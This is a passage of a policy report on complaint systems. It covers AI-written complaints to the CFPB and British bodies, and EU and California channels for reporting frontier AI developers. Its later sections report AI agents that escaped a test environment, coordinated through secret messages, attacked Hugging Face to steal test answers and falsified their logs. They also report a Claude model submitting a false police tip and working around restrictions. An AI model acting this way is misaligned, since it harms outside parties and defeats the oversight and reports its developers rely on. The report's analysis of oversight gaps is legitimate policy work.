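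The two complaints do little to settle the question, since applicants who cannot see the harm would be as quiet as applicants who have suffered none. Other evidence could separate the two explanations:

| Test | If there is little harm | If the harm is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Demand hiring records from a random sample of employers, including those that posted nothing | Most use no covered tool or have a current audit | Many use a covered tool without an audit or notice |
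| Compare published audits with unpublished ones | Impact ratios are similar | Unpublished ratios are lower |
| Send employers matched applications that differ only in the name, suggesting a different sex or race | Success rates are similar | Success rates differ |
| Tell randomly chosen applicants that software assessed them and how to complain | Complaints stay rare | Well-founded complaints rise |

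Demanding records would be the most informative test, and DCWP's commissioner can subpoena them. Researchers could send matched applications without the city's help, but they would not always know whether software or a recruiter had caused a difference in results. Telling applicants about the software would show whether they stay quiet because they don't know about it. If complaints stayed rare, though, applicants might have decided that complaining was not worth the trouble.

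The auditors recommended that DCWP find out why people so rarely complain, but DCWP declined that recommendation, among others. The New York City Council has since ordered its own study in *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which requires a published report on how algorithmic tools and hiring software affect employees. That report could supply some of the missing evidence if it also covers applicants whom employers rejected.

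## AI-written complaints at the US consumer finance bureau and British ombudsmen

New York City received roughly two complaints about hiring software in two years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees banks, lenders and credit bureaus, received 6.6 million complaints in 2025. Most of them concern ordinary credit reports, not AI systems, but chatbots have made complaints much easier to write. British public bodies report the same problem.

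### How the CFPB handles a complaint

A 2010 law requires the CFPB to set up reasonable procedures for giving consumers a timely written response (CFPB, 2025). The agency does this mainly by forwarding each complaint to the company, which has 15 calendar days to write a response. If the company needs longer, it must explain the delay and finish within 60 days.

The company also categorizes its response. It can report that it paid money, gave another kind of relief such as correcting a credit report, or explained why it would do neither. It can also return the complaint without a full answer, for instance if it suspects fraud. The CFPB publishes most complaints in a public database that lists the company, the subject and the type of response.

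In 2025 the CFPB sent 5.98 million complaints to more than 4,000 companies, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). It sent 97% of the complaints within a day. Companies responded on time to 99.6% of them, but missed the deadline for 31% of student loan complaints. They reported giving an explanation without relief in 53% of cases, non-monetary relief in 37%, and monetary relief in less than 1%.

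Companies reported paying consumers $104.8 million in total. Only 2% of that went to people complaining about credit and consumer reports, who filed 88% of all complaints. The CFPB doesn't check whether a complaint is true or decide who is right, so a company may reply promptly but inadequately.

### Did complaints rise fivefold?

| Year | Complaints received | Compared with the previous row |
|---|---|---|
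| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 2.8 times as many |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 1.7 times as many |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 1.9 times as many |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 2.1 times as many |

*Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold* (Chen, October 2026) reported a fivefold increase "by September 2026". The 2025 total of 6.6 million is four times that of 2023 and nearly 19 times that of 2019. A fivefold rise to 6.6 million would have started from about 1.3 million, which lies between the 2021 and 2023 totals, so the claim probably compares 2025 with 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. September 2026 may only be when somebody made the claim.

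Chen credited the finding to the researcher Chris Schmitz and wrote that ordinary people with new tools, not fraudsters, caused the surge. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) are more cautious in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They collected 84 surges in demand for government services that officials or reputable outside sources had linked to AI, but they state that their method cannot show how much of any surge AI caused.

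### What else could explain the rise

Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI chatbots cannot explain the early growth. There are two estimates of how much complaint text AI helped to write in later years.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues analysed 687,241 complaints to the CFPB in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). They estimated the AI-assisted share of the whole collection from statistical patterns in the wording, without judging any single complaint. The estimate was 1.5% before ChatGPT, which is the method's error rate. It rose to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% in August 2024.

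In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) used software to score 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024 for signs of AI writing. They counted a complaint as AI-written only if it scored at least 99%, and the share that did so rose from almost nothing to 9.8% by March 2024. This strict test would miss many complaints that people had drafted with AI and then edited, which would lower the measured share.

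If 18% of the 2024 complaints were AI-assisted and none of these people would have complained without AI, AI would account for about 574,000 complaints, or 38% of the increase from 2023. The true number was probably smaller, since some of these people would have complained anyway. The AI share also grew by only 2.4 percentage points while complaints roughly doubled.

This calculation has three weaknesses. Both studies depend on complaints whose narratives the CFPB had published, which make up only about 22% of the database according to Cobalt Intelligence's *CFPB pulls 3M complaint narratives*. Newer models may also write text that is harder to detect. Neither study covers 2025, when complaints doubled again.

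Credit repair firms, which charge customers to improve their credit records, are another likely cause. They often do this by disputing entries, and US law gives them an incentive because a credit bureau must delete any entry it cannot verify, even if it is true. The CFPB also blames social media influencers who encourage followers to complain, and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores. One TikTok scam promised money from a fictitious settlement with Zelle, a payment service. According to American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff*, it led to about 15,000 complaints in two months, a very small share of the yearly total.

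Credit reporting complaints rose from about 155,000 in 2019 to 5.8 million in 2025, while all other complaints combined roughly quadrupled. This pattern fits the credit repair explanation better than a general effect of chatbots, which can write about a mortgage as easily as a credit report. Georgia residents also filed more than 20 times as many complaints per person as Vermont residents, although people in both states can use the same chatbots. Differences in people's finances may explain some of that gap.

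The CFPB has described its system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026), but the agency's own figures don't support such strong language. Companies returned about 469,800 complaints as suspected fraud in 2025, 8% of those they received. A single credit bureau made more than 90% of these returns, so all other companies together reported fewer than 47,000. That bureau may attract far more fraud, or it may use the label more freely. The CFPB found that companies used the response categories differently.

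The three largest credit bureaus reported non-monetary relief in more than 1.3 million complaints in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025, an increase of about 60%. The total number of complaints doubled over the same period, so the newer complaints seem to have succeeded less often, but hundreds of thousands of them still led to a change. Some of those changes may have removed accurate entries that the bureaus could not verify.

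The CFPB's counting method also inflates the total. A person can complain about up to four companies in one session, and the agency counts each complaint separately, so someone with the same mistake on three credit reports can add three complaints. The agency says people now file more complaints per session and return more often.

The CFPB's retreat from enforcement may also have contributed to the rise in complaints. EconoTimes' *Democratic Senators Seek CFPB Revival After Complaint Surge* (2026) summarises a Guardian analysis that found rising complaints against firms whose cases the CFPB had dropped. The firms may have behaved worse once the cases ended, but complaints against them might also have risen along with complaints overall.

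### Do AI-written complaints win more often?

Shin and colleagues found that, among complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief to 49.3% of those that detection software rated as AI-written and 39.9% of those it rated as human-written. This gap of 9.4 percentage points may not reflect the effect of using AI, because people who use it may differ from people who don't in other ways that affect the outcome.

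To separate the two, the researchers looked for factors that make people more likely to use AI but should not otherwise change a company's decision. They chose the share of households with internet access in a person's postal area and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, both of which predicted AI use. Using only the variation in AI use that these two factors explained, and controlling for income, education, type of problem and the content of the complaint, they estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2 points either way.

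The estimate depends on an assumption that may not hold. People in areas with many languages may have different credit problems, or more credit repair firms nearby, which could affect the outcome without any help from AI. However, neither factor had a significant link with relief before ChatGPT existed, which supports the assumption.

The researchers also ran three online experiments in which a total of 1,010 participants played complaint handlers. The complaints they read contained the same facts, but AI had edited some to be clearer and more professional. The edited versions were more likely to win relief. Participants may not behave like a bank's staff, but the experiments don't depend on assumptions about neighbourhoods, so the two kinds of evidence support each other.

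If handlers respond to the writing as well as the facts, people who write badly were losing some complaints they should have won. Shin and colleagues also found that people who used AI would have been less likely to get relief without it than similar people who did not use it. Liang and colleagues estimated that AI use was higher in areas with fewer graduates, at 19.9% against 17.4%. AI therefore seems to help some of the people who fared worst under the old system. The advantage may shrink as more people use AI, because polished complaints will stand out less.

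### Staff cuts and new conditions for complaining

The CFPB has been shrinking while complaints grow. WTOP reported in May 2026 that the CFPB's latest staffing proposal would cut the team that handles complaints by 40% from its size at the start of 2025. If complaints stayed at the 2025 level, each remaining employee would have about three and a half times as many as in 2024. Software forwards most complaints, so the heavier workload would affect the checks of companies' answers and the complaints that a person must read.

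The agency has also made complaining harder. On 4 February 2026 it began warning people not to complain about a credit report unless they have already disputed the entry with the credit bureau. The Consumer Federation of America objected that the warnings appear before every kind of complaint, including those about mortgages and debt collectors. People must also declare that their information is true and that they have disputed the entry, according to JD Supra's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*.

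Days earlier, the credit bureaus' trade association had asked the CFPB to require more personal information from complainants, such as date of birth. The National Consumer Law Center's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Moves to Protect Credit Reporting Companies* called the agency's review of the system an apparent response to that request.

PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) covers further changes that the CFPB announced on 24 June. People who create an account must now verify both an email address and a mobile number, and anyone complaining for someone else must disclose it. The CFPB is also considering letting credit bureaus return complaints from people who have not first disputed the entry. It now counts a complaint as backlog only after 30 days, so its reported backlog will be smaller even if it handles complaints no faster.

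Industry representatives and consumer advocates disagree about these conditions in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. One industry view is that false complaints bury real ones. April Kuehnhoff, a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center, replied that the CFPB was discouraging genuine complaints just as they had risen sharply. The rule on disputing first has a reasonable basis, because the law already requires credit bureaus to investigate disputes. In 88% of credit reporting complaints, consumers said they had first tried to resolve the problem with the company, although companies report different rates. The warnings are much harder to justify for people with mortgage problems, because the rule does not apply to them.

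The CFPB then announced on 14 August that it would no longer publish people's own accounts of their problems, according to Orrick's *CFPB ceases publication of complaint narratives and visualizations* (2026). It will still collect complaints and share them with other regulators. The CFPB argued that the accounts are unverified and one-sided and needlessly harm companies' reputations. Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the agency, called the accounts "the earliest warning system we have" in Protect Borrowers' *Trump CFPB Buries Financial Companies' Abuses*.

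Complaints can reveal a pattern even if, as the CFPB rightly says of its own, nobody has checked them. NHTSA's staff found the pattern in Tesla's driving software by reading unverified complaints. Without new accounts to analyse, outside researchers will also struggle to repeat the studies of AI writing, so they may be unable to test the CFPB's claim that AI is flooding the system.

### The British evidence

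In November 2026 TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer* reported that British councils and other public bodies were receiving more and longer complaints, and that many staff blamed chatbots. The complaints can cite sources that do not exist or are irrelevant to the case. Staff are doing the extra work without extra money. A false citation takes little effort to generate, but a caseworker may search for some time before concluding that the ruling does not exist.

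Schmitz and colleagues list two more British examples: small money claims in the civil courts and public consultations on local development plans. Both now receive more submissions, and the submissions are more complex. Of their 84 cases, 90% involved longer or more complicated requests and 60% involved more requests. In nearly all the cases, AI wrote the text and a person did the rest. The sample probably overrepresents AI writing, because officials notice AI-written prose more easily than an AI-completed form.

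The Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between British customers and financial firms. Unlike most ombudsmen, it can bind the firm if the customer accepts its decision. In *The five-minute complaint and the five-day investigation*, published in August 2026, Buck (2026), the chief executive of the financial firm GSI Group, described a complaint to a financial firm that covered investment performance, data protection, the adviser's conduct and several other subjects. Some points needed proper investigation, while others rested on assumptions that staff could check quickly. Buck did not know whether AI had written the complaint, and called that week's reforms to the Financial Ombudsman Service well timed. Buck has an interest in reducing complaints because GSI Group has to answer them, and one complaint of unknown authorship is weak evidence about AI.

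The main argument on the other side is that AI helps people express legitimate concerns, which even Buck accepts. Formal procedures have always filtered out people who lack time, confidence or legal vocabulary, including many with a good case. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33%, according to research that Schmitz and colleagues cite. Few people would call those extra reports abuse. On this view, a surge in complaints reflects how many people the old procedure kept out.

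The American studies support the argument when complainants have limited English or less education, but they don't examine invented citations, which waste staff time and can harm the complainant's case.

Knowing how often the additional complaints succeed would help show whether they have merit. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, blame AI for most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants' chances of winning had improved. But if those chances stayed the same, 55% more people would be winning, and most of the new claims would be as good as the old ones. If the success rate had fallen sharply, the courts would have a better reason to call the increase a flood.

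### How a queue grows

If a complaints body with no backlog received 1,300 cases a month and closed 1,000, its queue would grow by 300 a month and reach 3,600 after a year. Someone who complained then would wait 3.6 months before staff reached the case. The body would start to miss a three-month deadline after ten months.

Longer complaints have the same effect. If only 1,000 cases arrive each month but each takes 30% more time to read, staff can close about 770 a month, and after a year a new complainant again waits 3.6 months. If both changes happen together, the wait is about 8.3 months. A body that tracks only the number of complaints would miss the delay caused by their length.

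Hiring 30% more staff would stop the original queue from growing but would not shorten it. To clear the 3,600 waiting cases within another year, the body would have to close 1,600 a month, which would take 60% more staff.

The CFPB avoids most of this because companies answer the complaints, so its capacity grows with the number of complaints. Ombudsmen who investigate each case don't have this advantage, and neither do dispute bodies like Appeals Centre Europe, whose eligible caseload grew ninefold in a year.

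### Remedies and whom they would shut out

| Remedy | What it would reduce | Whom it could shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee for every complaint | The number of complaints | People with little money, especially in disputes over small sums |
| Fee for paid representatives | Mass filing by firms | People who cannot complain alone, if firms drop small cases |
| Identity checks and a rule on complaining to the company first | Duplicates and complaints filed without consent | People without their own phone, or who have given up on the company |
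| Grouping similar cases | Repeated work on the same fault | People whose case differs in a detail that matters |
| AI triage | Time spent sorting and reading | People whose writing the software rates as weak |
| Short structured form | Length and irrelevant material | People whose problem does not fit the form |

Fees quickly reduce the number of complaints. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests after a wave of AI-generated requests. In the illustrative queue, a fee that deterred 300 people a month would stop the growth. But if four in ten complaints deserved a remedy and the fee deterred good and bad complaints equally, 120 people with a good case would give up every month. Credit repair firms could pass the fee on to their customers, so it might deter individuals more than the firms that caused much of the increase.

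Charging representatives is fairer. In April 2025 the Financial Ombudsman Service began charging law firms and claims companies for most cases they bring, while individuals can still complain for free. The charge doesn't affect people who use a chatbot instead of a claims company. Dutch reformers tried to weaken the same incentive by stopping claims companies from collecting fees on certain disputes over property valuations.

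Identity checks can reduce the number of complaints by letting an agency limit how often each person files, but they don't make complaints shorter. The CFPB's mobile number requirement is a small obstacle for most people but a serious one for someone who shares a phone or relies on a relative to file for them.

Grouping similar complaints can reduce the work without turning anyone away. Suppose 400 of the 1,300 monthly complaints in the example concern one fault, and staff can settle them together in the time that 100 cases normally take. The monthly workload then falls to the equivalent of 1,000 cases, and the queue stops growing. Grouping suits a shared error, such as income averaging in Australia's welfare debts. It suits credit reports less well, because each person's entry may be wrong for a different reason. Agencies that dismiss complaints in groups risk dismissing some that differ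 from the rest. German and Japanese officials have already dismissed public consultation responses in batches.

Governments adopted AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, mostly for a single step such as analysing public comments. Software can sort complaints by product or predict how a company will respond, and *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) reviews several attempts using the CFPB's data. But a model trained on past decisions will probably also learn the handlers' preference for polished writing. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines this risk in language models that decide bank complaints. Before using such a tool, an agency could test it for this preference by submitting the same facts in fluent, clumsy and AI-polished versions and checking that the result stays the same. Until a tool passes, an agency could use it to put complaints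 in order, as long as a person reads any complaint before the agency rejects it.

A short form with fields for what happened, when, and what the person wants would limit length more directly than any of these, and would leave little room for invented legal citations. But a fixed list of categories hides new kinds of failure. The Maryland Tesla owner's misfiled complaint was useful only because the owner could also describe the drive in free text. A form therefore needs at least one free-text box, with a word limit.

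## Complaint channels for developers of the most advanced models

People harmed by the most advanced AI models may not know which company they are dealing with or what went wrong, because some of the worst known failures have happened in companies' internal tests. People who complain about a bank or a credit report usually know both. By the summer of 2026, the EU and California had official channels for reporting concerns about the developers of these models. The public can use some of these channels, but they guarantee little in return and do not cover many of the most important failures.

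### Three ways to reach the European AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build products on. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can use these powers without a complaint, but it may need others to tell it about problems.

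| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | What the person gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool (Article 85) | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not the duties on general-purpose models | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit |
| Channel for downstream providers (Article 89(2)) | Companies that build AI systems on a general-purpose model | The duties on general-purpose models | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible |
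| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the developer | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | A secure inbox for progress and follow-up questions |

The complaint tool is the only one of these routes open to everyone. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the AI Office supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT belongs to the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model, and the Grok feature on X seems to belong to both. If a bank builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, complaints about it go to a national authority instead.

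The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* page tells people not to use the form for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties on general-purpose models, including the duty to test the most powerful ones and reduce their risks. A user could therefore use the form to complain that a chatbot failed to disclose that it was a machine, but not that its developer had skipped safety tests on the underlying model. Complainants must give their name, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged breach.

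*Article 85* of the EU AI Act gives complainants no right to a decision. Complaints "shall be taken into account" in market surveillance, and authorities handle them under their own procedures. The article sets no deadline and doesn't require authorities to give reasons. By contrast, people who complain under the GDPR can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. The Act's *Recital 170* confirms that people keep any other legal remedies they have. Someone the AI Office ignores could also complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions.

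Companies that build on another firm's model, such as an advertising firm selling a copywriting assistant, have a better route for complaints about the model itself. The EU AI Act's *Article 89* gives them the right to complain to the AI Office if they set out the facts, name the provisions concerned and explain why they think the developer broke them. They submit the complaint by emailing a signed form. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) commits officials to examining the information, but not to reaching or reporting a decision.

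The advertising firm may hesitate to complain, however, because its product depends on the developer it would be accusing. According to PPC Land, the complaint includes the firm's name, the developer can read the file when it defends itself, and the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing the case.

The whistleblower tool seems to be the oldest of the three. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) dates its launch to late November 2025 and lists employees, contractors, shareholders and managers among its intended users. Users can stay anonymous while answering officials' questions through the inbox. Legal protection against retaliation began only on 2 August 2026, according to *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (Creatives Unite, 2025), so anonymity was the main safeguard for about eight months. The protection comes from an EU directive,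 so it will probably do little for the many employees of leading developers who work in the United States.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a *qualified alert*. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk, which would bring stricter duties. The European Commission has recruited 60 experts for the panel.

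According to Springlex (2025), a database of EU law, an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, which is 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. It must also set out the facts and the reasons for the panel's concern. The Commission may then use its investigative powers, but doesn't have to.

The panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, whereas someone using the complaint tool needs an infringement, so the panel could act before a model has harmed anyone or anyone has broken a rule. Its difficulty is getting evidence. Unless the Commission gets documents from the developer for them, members who rely on published research will see roughly what other outside experts see. The panel had held only one meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, so nobody can yet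 judge how readily it will use this power.

### California's reporting portal

California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The act requires the largest AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework that sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

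Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the portal as confidential but does not mention replies to people who submit reports.

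According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, Cal OES "shall" review reports from developers but "may" review reports from the public. A member of the public who files a report therefore has no right to a review or an answer. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, whereas anyone can read car owners' complaints in NHTSA's database. From 2027 Cal OES must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which can leave out any public report that staff never reviewed.

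Few outsiders could complete the form properly. Filers are asked to give the date of the incident, describe it briefly, explain why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, and say whether it involved a company's internal use of a model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that an incident can qualify if someone dies or is injured because a model was stolen or tampered with or because its developer lost control of it, or if a catastrophic risk leads to harm. An outsider could know about an injury without knowing that a developer had lost control of a model.

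The first major test of the threshold came in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps without supervision, ran on experimental OpenAI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. About 1,200 agents found a message board where others had left secret messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

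At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 covers some dangerous deception by models even when no one is injured, but not when it happens during an evaluation. A Cal OES spokesperson said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

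A high threshold spares an office from reading thousands of trivial reports, a reasonable aim after what has happened at the CFPB. But OpenAI later told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if several other developers had as many incidents, Cal OES would receive a few hundred reports, which the developers would have to write and a small team could read.

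The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to answer concerns, but only those raised by certain insiders. A large developer must let employees who work on critical safety risks raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must then send them monthly updates on its investigation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the law extends protections for whistleblowers.

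### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

The attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The first test of this power came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, publicly alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards at this level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could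 also work independently over long periods, and that its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, read the documents and disagreed. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of working independently. OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Outsiders could dispute OpenAI's reading of its framework, but they could not repeat the internal assessments behind its decision.

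The second set of allegations relied less on hidden facts. In May OpenAI published another document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. In it, the company committed to assess each new model in four categories, including loss of control, and to assign it a risk tier from one to three in each. In September the Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI had published no tiers for the models it had released since May, including GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group counted at least three violations during the year.

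OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under a separate framework, which has no category for loss of control, and described that framework as the basis of its safety work. This explains which tests OpenAI ran, but not why it left out the tiers it had promised. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them, in which case the outcome of the dispute would depend on what it had promised to publish. The September allegation is still the stronger one, because anyone can check whether the published safety reports contain the tiers.

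By early December neither set of allegations had led to a public finding or penalty under SB 53. In February the attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation, and it had no duty to tell the Midas Project anything more. The group did get answers from OpenAI through journalists who asked the company for comment.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. The Midas Project had made a similar accusation, but the similarity is not evidence that the group's allegations prompted the suit. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*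 (2026), OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem, which it said every major AI lab faces.

The state did not need SB 53 to bring the lawsuit, since older laws against misleading or endangering the public also apply to AI companies. But a nuisance suit usually follows some harm, while SB 53 was supposed to let the state intervene earlier, when a company stops following its own safety plan.

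### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

A much smaller incident shows how little these channels would catch. On 18 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. Claude filled in the tip form, saying it might know something about an unsolved murder.

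Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, a date that CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms. Officers then searched the site's records and found the tip, which had been there for 81 days. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger at the delay.

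The police probably had no official channel for reporting the tip sooner. California's portal accepts reports from anyone, but the tip caused no deaths or injuries. The EU's complaint tool does not cover an American police force's website, and a French force would have had to know that an AI had filled in the form and name the rule in the AI Act that this broke. No business customer could have complained, because Anthropic was running its own test. An employee who saw the test records could have reported the tip, but only after noticing it among a huge number of other records.

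The spam filter kept the false tip from detectives, but it also hid the evidence. If Claude's submissions had carried a label naming Anthropic and a contact address, the site's operators could have alerted the company within days, provided that someone checked the spam folder. A label would be easy to add, but a company might forget to include it in a test that is not supposed to reach real websites.

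Anthropic's own staff were best placed to find the tip early because they had the records of what Claude did. In an earlier case, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the company had to search those transcripts to identify models that had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic notified the affected organisations.

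Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the form submissions two days after the company told the police. The report also covers cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server or got around restrictions on data. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, notified the US government agencies whose sites were involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

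Anthropic disclosed more than the law required, and other developers may disclose less. A near-miss rule, modelled on the crash reports that carmakers must send to NHTSA, would make disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill. It could require AI developers to report any unauthorised action by a model on someone else's system, whether or not it caused an injury. The rule would not have alerted Anthropic to the tip any sooner, but it would have set a deadline for reporting once staff found it and given them a reason to look for such tips.

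### Why outsiders rarely see these failures

If a developer runs a million test tasks, each on a different website, and its model submits a false form in one of every 10,000, a hundred websites each receive one false form. Each operator deletes it as spam and has no reason to suspect a pattern, because only the developer can see all hundred. Job applicants who do not know that software rejected them are in a similar position, except that they know they applied for a job.

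Outsiders can sometimes see enough to complain. According to the attorney general's lawsuit, OpenAI maintained that it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own records, and the attack lasted about two and a half days. A smaller victim might not have noticed, or might have blamed an ordinary hacker. Mission Local reports that Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which the company had not disclosed.

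The developer's records may also be unreliable. The agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their activity logs, according to the independent report by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and the research group Redwood Research. Investigators of the Australian debt scheme could assume that its software had not altered files to hide what it did.

Complaints also take time to accumulate. NHTSA had 58 reports of Teslas breaking traffic law before it opened its inquiry, and each concerned one car. SB 53 is meant to prevent catastrophes, defined as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, so waiting for several of them to reveal a pattern would defeat its purpose. Even a single report can come too late, because a developer has 15 days to report an incident, about six times as long as the attack on Hugging Face lasted.

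Complaints can help prevent catastrophes only if smaller failures come first and someone outside the company can see them. Some smaller failures have already happened. Most of the behaviour in Anthropic's October report was what the company calls persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The same tendency in a more capable model doing more dangerous work could cause much more damage. But Anthropic, not the websites, noticed the pattern.

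### Insiders, business customers and evaluators

Defenders of the new channels can reply that the public does not have to see everything if better-informed people can report it. Employees know what happens in internal tests, business customers see whether a developer provides the documents it owes them, and outside evaluators can examine a model directly.

Employees have the best view of what happens inside AI companies, and many are willing to speak. Mission Local reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. But a general warning gives a regulator much less to work with than a report of a particular failure. Employees can report only what they notice, and OpenAI says its staff did not know that the agents had escaped until Hugging Face told them. However, OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity earlier,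 in May. An employee who saw that activity and suspected a breach of the AI Act could have used the EU's whistleblower tool, but might have been easy to identify if only a few colleagues had access to the same records.

Business customers see less. A firm that builds on a model will know if the technical documentation never arrives or omits something the law requires, so the downstream channel suits that kind of breach well. But the firm cannot see how the developer tests its next model. The Commission also limits the channel to models on the EU market, so it probably does not cover failures by experimental models that nobody outside the company has used, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

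The Hugging Face attack is the best test of what outside evaluators can add. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate it, and much of what the public knows about how the agents cooperated comes from their report in late August. But OpenAI let the researchers study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the irregular activity had started earlier. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company investigated and fixed the failure. Calvin praised the report but noted that it left open what OpenAI knew and when.

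The report supports the defenders' main point. With access to internal records, the researchers could describe the agents' secret messages and falsified logs, which outsiders would have struggled to find. Members of Congress who demanded key records from OpenAI got little, according to Mission Local. But METR and Redwood had this access because OpenAI allowed it. A developer can refuse access or narrow the terms next time, so evaluators who depend on future invitations have a reason to be careful about what they publish. No law requires the developer to respond to the findings.

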